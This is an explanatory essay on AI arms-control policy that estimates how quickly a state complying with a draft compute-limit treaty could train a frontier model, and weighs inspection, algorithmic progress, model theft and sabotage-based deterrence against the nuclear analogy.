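China and Iran have both faced American restrictions for years, but China keeps a growing share of its researchers while Iran loses many. Controls on chips and chip-making tools left most of China's economy alone and increased the demand for engineers who could find substitutes. Sanctions on Iran, by contrast, cut off banking, oil sales and ordinary trade, so universities and companies could not pay competitive salaries or buy equipment. China also had a huge technology industry before the controls began, and its researchers can work on models that people use around the world. Sanctions don't explain the whole difference, because Iran's repression and wars would have driven many people out anyway.

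A chip that the United States refuses to sell to China may go to an American customer, but a Chinese student who can't get an American visa usually stays in China. Historically, about 90 percent of Chinese students who earned doctorates in the United States remained there long term, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. At that rate, if the United States admits a hundred such students, China gets about ten back with American training. If it admits none, China keeps all one hundred, though some will be less well trained. The refusal leaves China worse off only if those ten would be worth more to it than the hundred.

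That is possible, since a few people like Yang Zhilin can matter enormously. It has become less likely as Chinese universities have improved, because students now give up less by staying home. The backfire claim is therefore more convincing for researchers than for chips, at least when the excluded country can offer them good work. Iran mostly can't, and a US visa refusal may only send an Iranian engineer to Turkey or Germany.

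## Calculating how close to an AI limit a state could wait

No treaty limits frontier AI, so no state can yet wait just below such a limit. But several groups have drafted such a treaty, and the numbers in their drafts can be used to estimate how quickly a compliant state could exceed the limit.

### What a draft treaty would allow

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, could lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but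 nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their agreement would limit training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform).

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
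| Owning a cluster of accelerators | Above the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025 | The cluster must be in a declared facility open to inspectors |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same limits, which are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, took about three times the banned amount of compute, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds pointed out that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold for high-risk general models at 10^25 FLOP, and that California sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26. MIRI replies that it makes sense to start low because the compute needed for a dangerous model is unknown and algorithms will improve before any agreement takes effect.

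Other proposals have the same basic design. The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would impose a worldwide moratorium above a set amount of compute. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms.

Under the MIRI draft, each member would have 120 days to register its larger clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips and how they are connected, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Before a training run in the monitored range, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would review the code, the data and the estimated compute, and both would have to approve in writing. They would also check that the run used only methods on an approved list. In other data centers, the main task would be to distinguish training from inference (running a finished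 model). At first this would require continual physical access, because today's chips can't securely report what they are doing.

A member could therefore wait just below the limit without breaking any rule. It might own 100,000 registered accelerators that run old models for businesses, and have a good collection of training data, experienced engineers and several downloaded open-weight models.

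### How long the training run would take

The simplest estimate of breakout time for AI divides the work by the rate at which the chips can do it:

Breakout time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of their top speed that chips achieve in practice. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, together perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes them 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. On 10,000 accelerators it takes about 290 days.

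That is roughly the speed of an H100. If utilization stayed the same, the 29 days would fall to 13 with Nvidia's faster B200 and rise to 37 with Huawei's Ascend 910C.

The same 100,000 chips would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within twelve hours, so a state that had expelled its resident inspectors could cross the legal line before new ones arrived. It would gain very little, because better models are already free to download. The breakout time that matters is the time needed to train a model that would change the state's position. Nobody knows how much compute that would take, so the figure of 10^26 FLOP is only an illustration.

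Scher and colleagues acknowledge that letting members keep their chips might make breakout time too short. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They let members keep chips so that existing AI could still be used, and rely on inspection and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

### Waiting while algorithms improve

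While a state waits, the compute needed for a given capability may fall each year as developers find better algorithms and data. Estimates of the rate vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several, including one, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for initial training halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. An informal essay, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

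The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It takes a level of capability, finds the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with successively less compute, and fits a line through them. The median across levels is a 16-fold reduction in compute each year, while a weighted average gives 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a similar check for later models that match an earlier one with less compute. Both methods rely on few models, and developers may have trained the newer ones to do well on the tests.

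The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The figures from Epoch AI and MIRI include post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions, but the 2.7-fold figure does not. The table shows, for several rates, how long a 10^26 FLOP run would take after one year of waiting.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
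|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 3-fold | 10 days | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 60-fold | 12 hours | 5 days | 48 days |

The last column is the most worrying for inspectors. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data center with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect them to struggle below 100. A cluster of 1,000 chips could do the work in 29 days once the compute needed had fallen a hundredfold. That drop would take about four years if the requirement fell threefold each year, two years at tenfold, and little more than one at sixtyfold.

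However, a small cluster might not benefit that much from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023 may come from two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. Epoch AI reports that, in the paper's experiments, replacing an older type of network with a modern one cut the compute needed 6-fold for a very small run and 26-fold for a run thirty times larger. These experiments were far smaller than any frontier run, so it is uncertain how well the pattern holds at that scale.

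The gains also depend on research continuing somewhere. The MIRI draft would restrict research on general AI methods, because a fixed limit on compute becomes less useful as methods improve. If the restrictions worked, the waiting state would stay near the first row of the table. Enforcing them would be hard, but Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so a government might have trouble recruiting many of the best in secret.

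### Shortcuts and delays

Instead of training from scratch, a state can start with an open-weight model, as in the European proposal for AI latency. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the leading closed models by only months. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at 50 percent utilization in a faster but less precise number format, would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The same chips could therefore reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training in about 73 days. A cluster of that size needs no registration, so a state could train up to this limit without inspectors noticing.

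Suppose the state then broke the limit, and improving the model it had downloaded took 1 percent of the compute in the original example. A cluster of 1,000 chips at 40 percent utilization would finish in 29 days instead of nearly eight years. The 1 percent figure is invented, and further training may not be able to turn an older model into a frontier one, however much compute the state used. An agreement would also stop the supply of better open-weight models, so the state would have to start from one it had downloaded beforehand.

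A stolen model would require no training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the parameters of the largest open-weight models at about one terabyte, which an ordinary gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. He adds that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

The formula also leaves out most of what can go wrong and, like the nuclear estimates that count only the time to make weapon material, assumes that everything else is ready. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state needs 60 days to prepare its data and try out small models, loses half a training run to a failure, and needs 30 days for post-training and tests. The total rises from 29 to about 133 days with 100,000 chips, and from 290 to about 524 days with 10,000.

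A hedger could do some of this work in advance by collecting data, practicing on runs below 10^22 FLOP, and keeping its engineers together to maintain commercial services. That would cut the 133 days to about 73. If better algorithms then reduced the compute needed tenfold, the total would fall to about 34 days. Nearly all of that time would go to post-training and tests, which extra chips would hardly shorten. The preparation resembles a state's work on a warhead before it has made the weapon material. Inspectors who only count chips would miss it, although the MIRI draft's controls on research might catch some of it.

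### Chips compared with weapon material

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium because states that control either can limit who develops a dangerous technology. The comparison works for supply, but waiting below an AI limit would be quite different from waiting below a nuclear one.

| | Weapon material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial use | Very little for highly enriched uranium, some for plutonium | The same chips serve banks, hospitals and universities |
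| Minimum quantity | The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium for a first bomb | None known |
| Position of the line | Physics fixes it | It moves as algorithms improve |
| Copying and theft | A thief has to remove heavy, detectable material | A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place |
| Value without crossing | Mainly bargaining power and reassurance | Income and military uses every day |

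A threshold state in AI is hard to define because there is no minimum quantity. An inspector who finds two kilograms of separated plutonium knows that it is too little for a standard first bomb. If the inspector finds 2,000 accelerators instead, they can calculate how long the chips would take to perform a given number of operations, but not whether the resulting model would be dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how Cold War inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical. They say that no comparable test can detect in advance the harm an AI system might do.

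Copying also makes it much harder for a state to reverse course after exceeding the limit, because it would have trouble proving that it had deleted every copy of the model. Inspectors can weigh the plutonium a state hands over, but Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model an unsolved problem, since training itself spreads copies over many chips and saves others along the way.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that these differences make nuclear policy a poor guide altogether. In their view, a state either has the bomb or doesn't, and even a crude one transforms its position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They also argue that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as effectively as weapon material. Chip production is concentrated, but they expect rivals to catch up, partly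 because export controls give those rivals a reason to. And if open-weight models are good enough for most business and military purposes, states have less reason to collect restricted chips.

This objection is strong against any plan to keep AI in general away from most countries, but weaker against a ban on the very largest training runs, which would leave ordinary uses alone. Horowitz and Kahn themselves allow that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, which would make crossing the limit matter much as it does with nuclear weapons. A state's reason to wait just below an AI limit depends heavily on whether such an advantage exists. If capability simply grows with compute, being close to the limit is worth only slightly more than being somewhat further away.

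### Easier to hide or easier to stop

Several of these differences favor a state that wants to hedge. It doesn't have to explain why it owns accelerators, and customers pay for them until it switches them to training. Barnett also warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it starts, and that they may already keep some in military data centers they would refuse to open. The prospect of exclusion could therefore increase the amount of hardware that an agreement's enforcers would later have to find.

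Dividing a run among many sites would make it even harder to detect. Based on MIRI's estimate for 16 H100s, about 200 clusters of that size could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. Slow connections between them would reduce that total considerably, but developers keep publishing better methods for distributed training. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but an inspector who visited one of the 200 sites would find nothing that needed registering.

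*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains why a state might resist inspection even if it meant to comply. To check that a run stayed below a limit, monitors might want to know how many chips a state has, how they are connected, and how busy they are. A rival would learn from the same information how quickly the state could mobilize its computing power. Inspection would therefore expose an honest state's breakout time, among other secrets. If the state responds by restricting access, others become less certain that it is complying and ask for more access.

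Daley compares this with the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection. Negotiators on AI might similarly leave out small or military clusters, and a hedging state would then know to put its chips in those.

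AI hedging may be easier to stop because only a small number of companies make advanced chips and the memory and machines they require. Barnett thinks that tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold, and that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers. A state could hide a centrifuge hall inside a mountain, but 100,000 accelerators would be harder to hide because they need a lot of electricity and cooling, and many such sites are already publicly known.

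The MIRI draft would deny chips to states that stayed out, while the United States, China and other members would keep theirs under inspection, so the states closest to the limit would be members. An outsider with 1,000 chips would initially need almost eight years to train a 10^26 FLOP model, compared with a month for a member with 100,000. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, the outsider would still need about five weeks for the run after waiting four years, and its chips would be old by then. With a tenfold yearly reduction, it would need less than a day.

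The chip supply makes AI hedging easier to stop at first, particularly hedging by outsiders, but this advantage then shrinks at a rate that nobody has measured well. A state's existing stockpile would also matter much more than its share of the world's chips, because an undeclared cluster of 1,000 accelerators is just as capable when the rest of the world has ten million as when it has one million.

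### When rivals threaten sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction already lets great powers restrain one another. Each state would hold back from an aggressive bid to dominate AI, knowing that its rivals would sabotage the project by anything from hacking a training run to bombing a data center.

Such a threat works better against a long training run than a short one. Suppose that rivals have a 2 percent chance each day of discovering and stopping a forbidden run. They would stop a run of 290 days almost every time, one of 29 days about 44 percent of the time, and one of three days about 6 percent of the time. Daley similarly writes of inspection that discovering a run after the state has copied the finished model gives "information, not a warning". Bombing the data center then would destroy the chips but probably not the model.

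If rivals attacked only states that started a forbidden run, the threat would make waiting below the limit more attractive, because a hedger would risk its chips and income only by crossing it. But as breakout time gets shorter, rivals have less time to notice that a run has begun and may strike a state that is still waiting. Iran was bombed without having built a weapon, and a state with an AI cluster could conclude from this that staying below the limit offers little protection.

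Commercial use of the chips might protect a hedger better. An attack on a data center that serves banks and hospitals would obviously harm civilians, and a government that had not yet broken any rule would have a strong claim to sympathy. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centers far from cities, which would make attacks less deadly but also make the threat of attack more believable, so a hedger might prefer to build near them.

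A state that feared sabotage might also scatter or hide its chips, but hiding them would alarm the rivals it feared, who might reasonably wonder why a commercial cluster needed to be secret. A state that mainly wanted to be left alone would do better to lengthen its breakout time in a way others could check. If it divided 100,000 accelerators among ten inspected sites with only slow connections between them, a 10^26 FLOP run at any one site would take about 290 days instead of 29. It could still sell nearly as much inference. The arrangement would reassure rivals as long as distributed training over slow connections remained inefficient.
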